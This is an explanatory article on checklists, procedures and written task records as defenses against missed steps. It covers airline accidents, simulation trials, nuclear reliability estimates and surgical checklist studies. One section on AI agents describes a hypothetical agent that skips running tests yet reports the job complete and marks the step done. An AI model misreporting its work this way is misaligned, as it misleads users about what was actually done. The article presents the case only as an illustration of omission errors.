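# Checklists, standard procedures and written task state as defenses against error, in people and in AI agents

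## What do checklists, standard procedures and written task state guard against?

A checklist is a written list of items to do or confirm at a set point in a task. Airline crews run one before takeoff, and surgical teams run one before the first incision. Both also follow standard procedures, which are prescribed sequences of actions for recurring tasks. Checklists and procedures exist largely to prevent omission errors, in which someone leaves out a required step rather than doing it wrongly. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now keep similar lists and notes.

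On March 2, 1994, the crew of a Continental Airlines jet at New York's LaGuardia airport saw odd airspeed readings and abandoned the takeoff at high speed, and the airplane ran off the runway. The crew had not switched on the pitot heat, which keeps the tubes that feed the airspeed indicators from freezing. In *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, Dismukes examined the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which federal investigators found crew error to be a cause. In five of them, including the one at LaGuardia, a forgotten routine step played a pivotal part. In two of the other four, the crew had not set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. All five crews were highly experienced and had carried out the missing step on thousands of earlier flights.

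### Why experts leave out steps they know

More knowledge would not have helped these pilots. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason divides an action into four stages. A person forms a plan, remembers the intention until the right moment, carries the action out, and checks now and then that it is going as planned. The person can miss a step at any stage, by overlooking it while planning, forgetting it when it is due, skipping it while acting, or failing to notice the omission when checking. Reason argues that omissions should therefore be the most common type of error, and he holds that they are.

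Skill makes some of these errors more likely. People can carry out a practiced sequence with little attention, which lets them think about other things but also lets their minds wander. Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". When the day's plan differs from the usual one, people can follow the usual one out of habit. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route that he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck hit a low railway bridge and six people died. Reason attributes about 40 percent of absent-minded slips to intrusions of this sort, in which a strong habit replaces the intended action.

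The best picture of how this happens at work comes from pilots' own reports. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, took a random fifth of the 2001 airline reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of voluntary accounts of incidents. They read all 1,299 and found 75, about 6 percent, that described a memory failure by a pilot. That is not a rate of forgetting, since nobody has to file a report and many reports gave too little detail to judge. The more telling figure is that 74 of the 75 involved prospective memory, which is memory for things one means to do later. Only one crew misremembered a fact. The researchers sorted the 74 by the factor that seemed to weigh most in each:

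| What went wrong | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The step had no adequate cue | 27 | A crew never called the tower and landed without clearance |
| Pilots stopped watching for the right moment | 19 | A pilot was looking for a switch while the airplane passed its assigned altitude |
| Habit took over | 14 | A crew stayed on an airway they flew several times a week and forgot a change of route |
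| The intention was poorly formed | 14 | After a change of runway, the heading selector still showed the old runway's heading |

Many reports fitted more than one row, so the counts are a rough guide.

Thirteen of the reports describe landings without clearance, and they show how much experts depend on cues. Normally the approach controller tells a crew to switch to the tower's radio frequency, and they do so at once. In the cases that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller told the crew to switch at a later point on the approach. When the airplane reached that point, the crew were busy and nothing in the cockpit reminded them to switch. Most of these crews discovered the omission just after touchdown, when they reached for the radio to switch to ground control as usual.

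That was too late to trap the error, which means to notice and correct it before it has consequences. Six other reports involved forgotten altimeter settings, and these incidents often ended better because a controller noticed the wrong altitude and alerted the crew.

Interruptions remove cues in much the same way. Dismukes describes an experiment with Dodhia in which people answered blocks of exam-style questions and were sometimes interrupted with a different block. They had to remember, without a prompt, to return to the unfinished block, and did so only 48 percent of the time. Showing a blank screen for four seconds at the start of the interruption raised this to 65 percent, and showing an explicit reminder to return for the same time did no better. The experimenters concluded that people need a moment to register that they are leaving something undone. Displaying "End of interruption"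 when the interruption was over raised the rate to 90 percent, although the message did not include an instruction to go back. So most participants still intended to return and lacked only a signal that it was time.

People sometimes forget the last step of a task once they have reached its main goal. They take their copies from a photocopier and leave the original on the glass, or take a drink from a vending machine and forget the change. Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, call this a postcompletion error. Their participants operated a simulated doughnut machine and had to clean it after making the doughnuts. They forgot the cleaning significantly more often when a 75-second interruption came just before it than when the interruption came anywhere else. Li and colleagues favor the explanation that each step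 in a learned sequence prompts the next, so an interruption most disrupts the step right after it. Such errors also vary with memory capacity and load. In earlier work by Byrne and Bovair, which Li and colleagues review, the error rate ranged from about 15 percent among people with high memory capacity and little else to remember, to about 75 percent among people with low capacity and a second memory task.

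Since the same steps go missing again and again, Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, turned from the person to the task. Love, Davis and colleagues, in *It's Not Just About Bricks and Mortar*, set out the features that make a step easy to omit, most of them from Reason and a few from other researchers:

- The step puts a heavy load on short-term memory.
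- Nothing that comes before it obviously leads to it.
- It repeats an earlier step. People tend to drop the second of two similar steps.
- The object it concerns is out of sight.
- It stands near the end of the sequence, when attention has moved on to the next job.
- It departs from the usual way of doing the task.

When a step has several of these features, their effects add up, and different people make the same omission. For example, people can forget the last page of an original in a photocopier because it lies under a closed lid, removing it comes at the end of the task, and no further page is waiting to replace it. Reason predicted from his list that this would be the most likely omission in photocopying. According to the journal's summary, compiled by Albert, 95 people then rated 15 possible omissions in that task and gave this one the highest rating. The ratings agree with the prediction,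 though they are impressions rather than counts of errors.

Some omissions are deliberate. Love and colleagues interviewed 59 people who worked on construction, mining, and oil and gas projects, and collected 85 cases of omission. They classed 51 of these as violations, meaning that someone left the step out on purpose. The step was typically a design review that the schedule seemed to leave no time for. A reminder does much less for someone who has decided to skip a step than for someone who has forgotten it. To address deliberate omissions, Love and colleagues look to motivation and the way the organization runs.

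### The crash of the Boeing Model 299

The pilot's checklist became standard after a prototype bomber crashed. On October 30, 1935, Major Ployer Hill, an experienced Army test pilot, took off from Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, on his first flight in the four-engine Boeing Model 299. The nose rose far too high, and at about 300 feet the airplane stalled, fell back onto the field and burned. Hill and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot, who had stood behind him to give advice, both died of their injuries.

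An Army board traced the crash to the elevator and rudder, which were still locked. Its findings, in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), leave open whether nobody tried to release the lock, the pilot pressed the release handle only partway, or he pressed it fully and the mechanism failed. The findings alone therefore don't establish the usual account, that the crew forgot. The co-pilot, Donald Putt, supported that account when he recalled that "neither Hill nor I had unlocked the controls", as reported in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*.

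Putt also described a change in the control locks that closely fits Reason's list. Earlier aircraft had used a piece of wood to hold each control surface still on the ground, with a red streamer that reminded the crew to remove it. The Model 299 instead had pins inside the structure, out of sight. The crew would also have had little warning during the takeoff run. The board thought it improbable that any pilot in that position would discover the problem before it was too late.

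Air Corps personnel responded with checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing, according to the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013). The idea dates back at least to 1918, when the commander of a British squadron wrote out the engine pressures, temperatures and settings that a pilot of the Bristol Fighter should check. But pilots had to learn such lists by heart, and the Royal Air Force still required this in 1937. The American crews had their lists on paper, which matters because a memorized list is open to the same failures as the steps on it.

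### What each device does

A standard procedure prescribes the order of work, such as the point in flight preparation when a pilot switches on the pitot heat. A fixed order also guards against forgetting steps, because after enough repetitions each action becomes the cue for the next. The crew loses that protection when something forces them out of sequence.

A checklist prompts a step or confirms that it was done. It need not contain the whole procedure, and airlines disagree about how much to include. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) found that one airline had 50 checklist items between engine start and takeoff, while another had 13 for the same type of Boeing 757.

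Written task state is a record, outside the worker's memory, of what is done, what is in progress and what remains. An ordinary paper checklist does not record which items are finished, so a crew that stops partway through has to remember where it was. Degani and Wiener name this as the paper checklist's main disadvantage. One US airline avoided the problem by using a mechanical panel for its checks before takeoff and landing. The pilot moved a plastic slide over each item after completing it, so only the open items stayed visible.

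Checklists also differ in when the work happens. With a read-do list, people read each item and do it before reading the next. During engine start, for example, one pilot reads out an item, then the other moves the switch and announces its new position. This method suits work that people do rarely or must do in an exact order. Its weakness, as Degani and Wiener point out, is that people go through the task only once. If something interrupts the sequence, a missed item can easily go unnoticed.

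With a do-verify list, a pilot first sets up the cockpit from memory, moving across the panels in a practiced order, and then uses the list to confirm the most important items. Airlines also call this flow-check. A pilot flying alone who has already lowered the landing gear would read "landing gear", look at the indicator lights, and go on. The check gives the pilot a second chance to notice a forgotten step, provided that the step is on the list.

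Challenge-and-response adds a second person. One pilot reads "flaps", both look at the flap setting, and the other states it, for example "15". Degani and Wiener use the term for a do-verify list that two pilots run together. In their account, the list backs up the initial setting of the controls, and the pilots back each other up. A read-do list run by two pilots has only the second safeguard. Citing a Boeing tabulation of 20 airlines, they report that most carriers favored challenge-and-response or combined it with read-do lists for a few phases such as engine start.

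All of these lists depend on someone checking each item before responding, as when a pilot looks at the flaps before saying "15". Rote compliance is saying the words or ticking the boxes without checking the items. A related problem is drift, where everyday practice gradually moves away from the written procedure. Misuse of checklists has contributed to fatal crashes.

### What an omission looks like in an AI agent's work

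An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a program that edits files or runs code, reads the result, and then calls another. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, also supplies the tools and determines what text the model receives. That text must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. On a long job, the record of calls and results outgrows the window, so the harness shortens the earlier part, usually by replacing it with a summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary omits a detail of the user's request, the model no longer has that detail unless it is also recorded somewhere the agent can look it up.

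Agents therefore keep written task state too. With a to-do tool, an agent writes and updates a list of tasks marked pending, in progress or completed. A plan file sets out the task's steps or requirements. The agent also keeps progress notes on what it has done, for its own later use or for the next session.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a password-reset page to a website, limit each visitor to five attempts an hour, and run all the site's tests before finishing. The agent builds the page and reports that the job is complete. If no code limits the attempts, the agent has left out a requirement. If the limit is there but the agent never ran the tests, it has skipped a step, and the user cannot tell this from the code. The to-do list may also show "run tests" as completed. This is a false completion mark, an item marked done although the step did not happen or did not succeed. A user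 who tries the new page once will not notice any of these errors, because the page works and a single attempt does not test the limit.

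## How far does a written list reduce missed steps?

The most direct way to test a written list is to count the steps people miss with and without it. Researchers have done this mostly in simulated medical emergencies, because they can stage the same crisis for many teams, film them and score the recordings. The scores show whether a team followed the guidelines. Finding out whether patients fare better takes studies of real operations.

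### The operating-room crisis trial

In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 teams from three Boston-area hospitals manage crises in a simulated operating room. The crises, such as cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and severe allergic reactions, are common across a large hospital but rare for any one clinician. The teams faced 106 scenarios in total, according to HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*. The researchers randomly assigned each team to manage half of its scenarios with a set of crisis checklists and half from memory. Each team was compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams could not explain the result.

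Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the project behind the trial, describes the scoring in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (2024). Three physicians watched the videos and marked each of 47 key steps, drawn from treatment guidelines, as done or not done. An outside physician who did not know what the trial was testing rescored a random 15 percent of the data.

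Teams missed 6 percent of the steps with the checklists and 23 percent without them. After adjusting for the hospital, the scenario, and any learning or fatigue over the day, the researchers found that the risk of missing a step with the checklists was 0.28 times the risk without them (95 percent confidence interval, 0.18 to 0.42). Every team missed a smaller share of steps when it had the lists.

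These figures compare having the lists at hand with not having them, whether or not participants used them. Some participants started with a checklist and put it down in the middle of the crisis, while others got better at using it as the day went on. So the 6 percent includes steps that people missed while nobody was reading the list. The trial took place in a simulator, and few surgeons took part.

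### Other trials, and some that found little

Several smaller studies found results in the same direction. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* summarizes two of them, one in a simulated surgical ward and one in a simulated intensive care unit. *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* compared 12 runs with a checklist to 12 without, and awarded points for each key step. In *Quality Evaluation of a Checklist for Intubation Preparation in Graduate Medical Education*, 57 residents (doctors in specialty training) prepared to insert a breathing tube.

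| Simulated setting | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-room crises | 23% of key steps missed | 6% missed |
| Surgical ward | 33% of critical steps missed | 10% missed |
| Intensive care unit | 7 key items done | 9 done |
| Emergency department | 56.3% of points scored | 81.9% scored |
| Preparing to intubate | 14 of 42 steps done | 22 of 42 done |

In the intubation study, residents who had the checklist still left out almost half of the steps. Nearly everyone in both groups gave the patient oxygen beforehand, so the list could do little to improve that step. Residents with the checklist were also no better at choosing the sedative and the paralyzing drug or at getting the doses right, which suggests that reminding a doctor to give a drug does not necessarily help the doctor work out how much.

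A larger trial found a much smaller effect than the operating-room trial did. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, 80 teams of residents went through 240 simulated emergencies. Cognitive aids (checklists, flowcharts and similar prompts) lowered the risk of missing an essential step by 9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 15 percent. These figures imply that teams missed around 60 percent of the steps without an aid and about half with one.

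Part of the explanation is that some teams did not use the aids as the trial intended. Among only the teams that followed the protocol, the reduction was 17 percentage points, or 28 percent in relative terms. That comparison probably overstates the aids' benefit somewhat, since teams that follow a protocol may also be better organized. Teams also picked the wrong aid in 4 percent of cases, which can't happen when a routine task has only one list.

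At least one trial found no significant effect. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* tested primary-care staff in their own workplaces, and contrasts this with earlier trials that tested volunteers in a simulator. The contrast applies only partly to the trial by Arriaga and colleagues, which also drew some participants at random from staff already on the schedule. The errors in the primary-care trial suggest another reason for the result. Many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask, and staff used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76 percent of instances. Staff did these steps wrongly rather than leaving them out, and a checklist does little to prevent that kind of error.

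Results for cardiac arrest are also weaker. *The impact of cognitive aids on resuscitation performance in in-hospital cardiac arrest*, a review that pooled simulation trials, included three trials with adult patients in which the same participants worked both with and without an aid. These trials found either a mild improvement or no statistically significant one. The design may hide some of the benefit, because participants who use the aid first can remember its steps when they work without it. According to the same review, an earlier review by an international resuscitation group found no study of such aids in real cardiac arrests.

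The trials therefore support the claim that a list greatly reduces missed steps when the emergency is unfamiliar, the list fits it, and the team reads the list. Teams often don't read the list outside the simulator. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, note that clinicians may use such aids inconsistently even when hospitals have them available.

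### Estimates from nuclear plants

Nuclear risk analysts calculate the chance of an accident from the chances that equipment and people will fail, so they need an error probability for each step. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gave draft probabilities for plant operators, and the final version followed in 1983. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a companion guide that applies the 1983 figures to a small loss of reactor coolant.

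In that example, operators follow an emergency procedure of more than ten steps with no place to check off completed steps. For a list of this kind, the handbook estimates the chance of omitting any given step at 0.01, with an "error factor" of 3. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by 3 gives about 0.0033 and 0.03, which analysts treat as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the possible values.

The handbook gives separate estimates for procedures that provide for check-off. The NRC guide treats this provision as one aspect of a procedure's quality, but it classes operators' proper use of an available checklist under the plant's administrative control.

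The basic estimates assume normal working conditions without stress. For experienced operators under moderately high stress, the guide doubles the estimate for step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five for tasks that involve continuous monitoring or doing several things at once.

All these numbers rest heavily on expert judgment. Swain and Guttmann derived them from related measures of performance and from experience, and considered them suitable for relative and rough comparisons. The NRC guide notes that many of the handbook's estimates are numerically identical. In its example, each of three errors has a probability of 0.01: an operator skips a step in a long written procedure, an operator forgets one of three tasks given orally, and a supervisor forgets to order the tasks at all. Because these errors are so different, the shared round number seems more likely to be an informed guess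 than a measured rate.

The operating-room trial suggests how far the true omission rate can be from the handbook's estimate of 1 percent per step. Doubling that estimate for stress gives 2 percent for an operator with a written procedure, but the surgical teams missed 6 percent of steps with checklists at hand and 23 percent from memory. An estimate made for trained operators should not be applied to a surgical team in a rare crisis, or the reverse.

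### How small omission rates add up

Even a low rate per step matters in a long task. Let *p* be the chance of omitting any one step and *n* the number of steps. The chance of doing a given step is 1 − *p*. If the omissions are independent, the chance of doing every step is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of omitting at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A person who has a 1 percent chance of missing each step in a 50-step procedure has a 0.99^50, or about 60.5 percent, chance of completing every step, and will leave something out in about 39.5 percent of runs.

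If they then run a check that catches a share *c* of the omissions, the chance that a given step stays undone falls to *p*(1 − *c*). If the check catches 80 percent, that chance is 0.002, and the chance that at least one of the 50 steps stays undone is 1 − 0.998^50, or 9.5 percent. The 80 percent is an illustration, but it is close to the reduction of roughly three-quarters in the operating-room trial.

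These results are sensitive to *p*. As *p* increases from 0.0033 to 0.03, the handbook's range, the chance of at least one omission rises from 15 to 78 percent without the check and from 3 to 26 percent with it. An analyst can be fairly confident that the check helps a good deal, but much less confident about how many runs will still contain an omission.

By the same formula, a team in an operating-room crisis with six key steps would miss at least one of them 79 percent of the time at the 23 percent miss rate per step seen without a list. At the 6 percent rate seen with a list, it would miss at least one 31 percent of the time. A list can therefore prevent most missed steps and still leave a substantial minority of cases with at least one step missed.

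### When the whole check is empty

So far the check has failed one item at a time. Rote compliance empties the whole check, so that it fails on every item at once. Suppose this happens in one run in ten. The check then traps 80 percent of omissions in nine runs and none in the tenth, and the chance that at least one step stays undone is:

0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 39.5% = 12.5%

Runs with an empty check make up a tenth of all runs but nearly a third of those that end with an omission. A check that never lapsed would do as badly only if its catch rate fell from 80 to about 73 percent. A fall to 78 percent would raise the share of runs that end with an omission from 9.5 to just 10.4 percent.

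A better list does not help when the crew go through it without checking the items. Even if it let crews catch every omission whenever they did check, the runs without checking would still leave an omission in about 4 percent of all runs.

Empty checks also let several omissions through at once. A check that traps 80 percent of omissions but is empty in one run in ten traps 72 percent on average, and it is instructive to compare it with a check that traps 72 percent every time:

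| Check on a 50-step task, *p* = 0.01 | At least one step stays undone | Two or more stay undone |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| Traps 80% every time | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Traps 72% every time | 13.1% | 0.9% |
| Traps 80%, but empty in one run in ten | 12.5% | 1.3% |

On the first measure, the check that is sometimes empty does slightly better than the steady one with the same average, because its failures are bunched into fewer runs. On the second measure it does worse, which matters most where one step is the backup for another. If an operator leaves a valve open and also skips the gauge reading that would have revealed it, a steady check will usually catch at least one of the two errors, while an empty check misses both.

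### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation makes four assumptions that don't hold in real work: every step is equally easy to forget, every item is equally easy to catch, omitting one step doesn't make other omissions more likely, and empty checks are spread randomly across runs.

People often miss steps in groups. In the NRC guide's example, operators adjust four valves as a single task, so an operator who forgets that task forgets all four. Elsewhere in the procedure, the water level in a tank is the cue for a series of valve changes, and an operator who does not monitor the level will make none of them. If the 50 steps fell into ten groups of five, and each group had a 1 percent chance of being omitted as a whole, only 9.6 percent of runs would contain an omission, but each of those runs would miss at least five steps.

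Hurry can also cause both omissions and an empty check in the same run. If *p* doubles to 0.02 in the runs where the check is empty, the chance of an undone step rises from 12.5 to 14.9 percent.

The person checking the work may also miss a step for the same reason that the person doing it did. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring (2009) teach a method called SPAR-H, which accounts for this by raising the chance of a second failure after a first. If *P* is the chance that the second task fails when considered alone, the adjusted chance is (1 + 19*P*)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*P*)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + *P*)/2 for high dependence. These formulas are working rules for risk analysts rather than measurements.

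A check that catches 80 percent of omissions has a *P* of 0.2. Under low dependence, its chance of missing an omitted step rises to 0.24, and the chance that at least one of the 50 steps is left undone rises from 9.5 to 11.3 percent. The chance of an undone step is 14.6 percent under moderate dependence and 26 percent under high dependence.

SPAR-H sets the level of dependence between two tasks according to whether the same crew does both, how close together in time they are, and whether they take place in the same location. If the same crew does the second task soon after the first and in the same place, SPAR-H treats the tasks as completely dependent. If the first task fails, the second is then certain to fail too, so a check done this way gets no credit. A check by a different crew has moderate dependence if done at once and low dependence if done later.

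## Did surgical checklists reduce deaths and complications?

Outside simulation studies, most of the evidence on harm to patients concerns the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items at three pauses: the "sign in" before anesthesia, the "time out" just before the first incision, and the "sign out" before the patient leaves the operating room.

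The WHO list works partly as a do-verify list, with items that have the team confirm details such as the patient's identity, the planned procedure and whether the patient has had any antibiotics needed. Other items start a conversation in which team members give their names and roles, and the surgeon explains how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. According to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*, the designers wanted better teamwork as well as fewer infections, safer anesthesia and an end to mistakes that should never happen in surgery. Because the list serves both purposes, it is hard to tell which part is responsible for any benefit.

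### The eight-hospital study

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported the first large test of a surgical checklist, at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterward, enrolling them consecutively so that nobody could pick favorable cases. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent (about 56 patients) to 0.8 percent (about 32 patients; P = 0.003), and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent (P < 0.001).

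The study had no control group. It compared the same hospitals at two times, so anything else that changed in between could have caused some or all of the difference. Deaths after surgery were already declining in many places. The later patients may have been healthier, or a hospital may have hired better staff. People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues collected data in both periods, so measurement alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but knowing that a new safety program had begun may also have made staff more careful.

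Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences between patients. According to a summary by Psych Safety, the improvement held after adjustment for the mix of cases, and in richer and poorer hospitals separately. The summary also says that Haynes and colleagues called the improvement "most likely multifactorial" and could not cleanly separate it from a Hawthorne effect.

### Studies with a comparison group

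In the Netherlands, six hospitals introduced a much longer checklist called SURPASS, which covers the patient's care from before the operation until discharge. Five other hospitals provided data for comparison. In the six hospitals that introduced the checklist, complications per 100 patients fell from 27.3 (95 percent confidence interval, 25.9 to 28.7) among 3,760 patients before its introduction to 16.7 (15.6 to 17.9) among 3,820 patients afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent (1.2 to 2.0) to 0.8 percent (0.6 to 1.1).

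Outcomes in the control hospitals did not change, so a general improvement in Dutch surgery cannot explain these results. But the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and a hospital that adopts a demanding new system may be improving in other ways too. We also can't infer much about the WHO list alone from this result, because more than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating room, where only the longer checklist applies.

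Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), tested the WHO checklist in a stepped-wedge randomized trial, in which every group eventually gets the intervention and chance decides the order. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals began without the checklist and then adopted it one after another, three to four weeks apart. Some specialties were therefore using the checklist while others were still waiting for it, which helps separate its effect from changes over time that affect everyone.

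Complications occurred in 19.9 percent of the 2,212 operations before the checklist was introduced and in 11.5 percent of the 2,263 in which the team completed all three parts of it, a difference of 8.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 6.3 to 10.5). The surgeons David Urbach and Justin Dimick later objected, in a debate with Haynes and Gawande titled *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), that this comparison leaves out patients whose teams did not comply. Including those patients changes the result little. The complication rate across all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced was 12.4 percent, a difference of 7.5 points (5.5 to 9.5).

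Those two rates imply that about 15 percent of the remaining 820 operations had complications, well below 19.9 percent, even though the teams had used only part of the list or none of it. Either using part of the list prevents many complications, or something besides the list lowered the rate. The mix of operations did change, with orthopedic surgery, which had relatively few complications, growing from 33 percent of the cases before the list to 55 percent of those with the full list. After adjusting for specialty, patients' health, urgency and calendar time, Haugen and colleagues still found about twice the odds of a complication without the list (odds ratio 2.01; 1.40 to 2.88). The adjustment makes a real effect more likely, but with only five specialties randomly ordered, chance could still have affected the result a lot.

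In the trial, the death rate fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Nearly all of the fall came from the smaller hospital, where the rate dropped from 1.9 to 0.2 percent. In the larger hospital, it dropped from 1.4 to 1.3 percent.

### Ontario's mandate

In July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and by then most had introduced one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this rapid adoption as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, it compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist with one beginning three months after. The first period included 109,341 procedures and the second 106,370.

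The adjusted risk of death was 0.71 percent before the checklist (95 percent confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.76) and 0.65 percent after (0.60 to 0.70). The risk of complications was 3.86 percent before (3.76 to 3.96) and 3.82 percent after (3.71 to 3.92). Neither change was statistically significant, and deaths did not fall significantly in any subgroup, including emergency patients and the elderly. In children's surgery in the province, the complication rate was 4.08 percent before the checklist and 4.12 percent after.

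The figures on deaths are more reliable than those on complications. Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, and they acknowledge that this method is not as good as reviewing patients' charts and may have hidden changes. Some results are odd, such as the recorded rate of deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), which more than doubled from 0.03 to 0.07 percent. A checklist is unlikely to cause clots, so the increase is at least as likely to reflect a change in what staff looked for or recorded.

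| Study | Design | Deaths | Relative change in deaths (95% interval) | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, WHO list | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | −47% (−65% to −18%) | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Netherlands, SURPASS | Before and after, with control hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | −47% (−66% to −17%) | 15.4% to 10.6% |
| Norway, WHO list | Stepped-wedge trial | 1.6% to 1.0% | −35% (−63% to +16%) | 19.9% to 12.4% |
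| Ontario, mostly a Canadian version | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% | −9% (−20% to +3%) | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The relative changes and intervals in the first three rows are approximations, calculated from the published rates on the assumption that each patient's risk is independent. The Ontario row uses the published odds ratio, which is close to a ratio of risks when deaths are this rare. Complication rates can't be compared between rows, because the studies defined complications differently and the Ontario study included many day surgeries.

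### Was the Ontario study too small?

Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, replied that the Ontario study was underpowered, meaning it had too little chance of detecting a real effect. The Health Care Blog's *Why Bad Research Makes It into Good Medical Journals* (2014) makes the same criticism, based on its own calculation. Urbach and colleagues had argued in their paper that a study of more than 200,000 procedures had enough power to detect the large effects seen earlier.

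The Ontario study's chance of detecting a fall in deaths depended on the size of the fall. If the true fall was the one Urbach and colleagues measured, from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a study of this size had only about a 40 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. For a relative fall of 18 percent the chance was above 95 percent, and the study would almost certainly have detected a halving. The data therefore rule out the halving of deaths that made the WHO checklist famous, at least for the way Ontario introduced it. They don't rule out a fall of 10 or 15 percent, which would still be a large benefit from a few minutes' work.

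The confidence intervals from the eight-hospital and Ontario studies overlap slightly, at a fall in deaths of just under 20 percent. Gawande cites a similar result from 74 hospitals of the US Veterans Administration (VA), where a program that combined a surgical checklist with team training reduced deaths by 18 percent compared with control hospitals.

Gawande also objected that many of the Ontario procedures, such as eye operations, carry almost no risk of death. Including day cases makes the absolute change in the death rate smaller but barely affects the relative change. Inpatients made up 39 percent of the procedures but, going by the adjusted rates, about 94 percent of the deaths. Their death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, a relative fall of about 8 percent, which is similar to that for all patients.

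Some defenders of the checklist have overstated the evidence for it. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, Bryce Taylor, who had helped lead Toronto's part in the eight-hospital study, and three colleagues took Ontario's P value of 0.07 to mean 93 percent confidence that 70 people died because teams did not use the checklist. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect, not the chance that the checklist would have prevented those deaths. An analysis that also adjusted for neighborhood income gave a P value of 0.13.

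### Was the list used, and for long enough?

Critics also argued that three months was too short. Gawande noted that deaths in the VA program took about three months to start falling, then fell every quarter for a year. The Ontario comparison covered the fourth to sixth months after introduction, so on the VA timetable it would have included only the start of a decline. But the eight-hospital study also compared three months before with three months after, according to NEJM Clinician's *Simple checklist reduces postoperative complications* (2009), and found a far larger change. Gawande replied that a few hospitals with eager leaders can adopt a list in weeks, while a whole province cannot. Urbach and colleagues found similar results with longer and shorter periods.

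The most serious criticism is that many teams were not really using the list. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but nobody audited the reports, and observers elsewhere have found much lower use than hospitals record. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, the physician Lucian Leape concluded that the list probably failed because it "was not actually used". Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational program.

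Urbach and colleagues had looked for a larger benefit at hospitals that adopted the checklist early, assuming these hospitals were more enthusiastic about it, but did not find one. This is weak evidence against Leape's explanation, because a hospital can adopt a checklist early and still use it badly. His explanation remains plausible but unproven without direct observation of Ontario's operating rooms at the time.

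### Were the early estimates too high?

Replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) objected that hardly anyone had considered the simpler possibility that the checklist did not work as well as people believed. They argued that all the steps on the list together could not halve deaths. Earlier research, some of it by Gawande, suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. Many items, such as confirming the patient's identity, had also been required in North American hospitals for years, so there were fewer omissions for the list to catch.

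They also pointed to a bias in studies that single out patients whose teams completed the list. Teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. In one Dutch hospital, Urbach and colleagues report, patients with a fully completed list had 0.23 times the odds of death of patients treated before the hospital introduced it, while patients with no list had 1.57 times those odds. The earlier patients had no list either, so its absence cannot explain why the later patients without one did worse. Those later patients must have been sicker on average, or different in some other way. This bias does not apply directly to the eight-hospital study, which counted consecutive patients whether or not the team completed the list.

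Selective publication may also have inflated the early estimates. Thousands of hospitals introduced the checklist, some improved by chance, and hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Urbach and colleagues avoided this bias by including almost every hospital in Ontario. A single Ontario hospital could hardly have detected an effect on deaths, because the median hospital performed 654 procedures in the first period, which at the average death rate means fewer than five deaths.

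### Scotland and South Carolina

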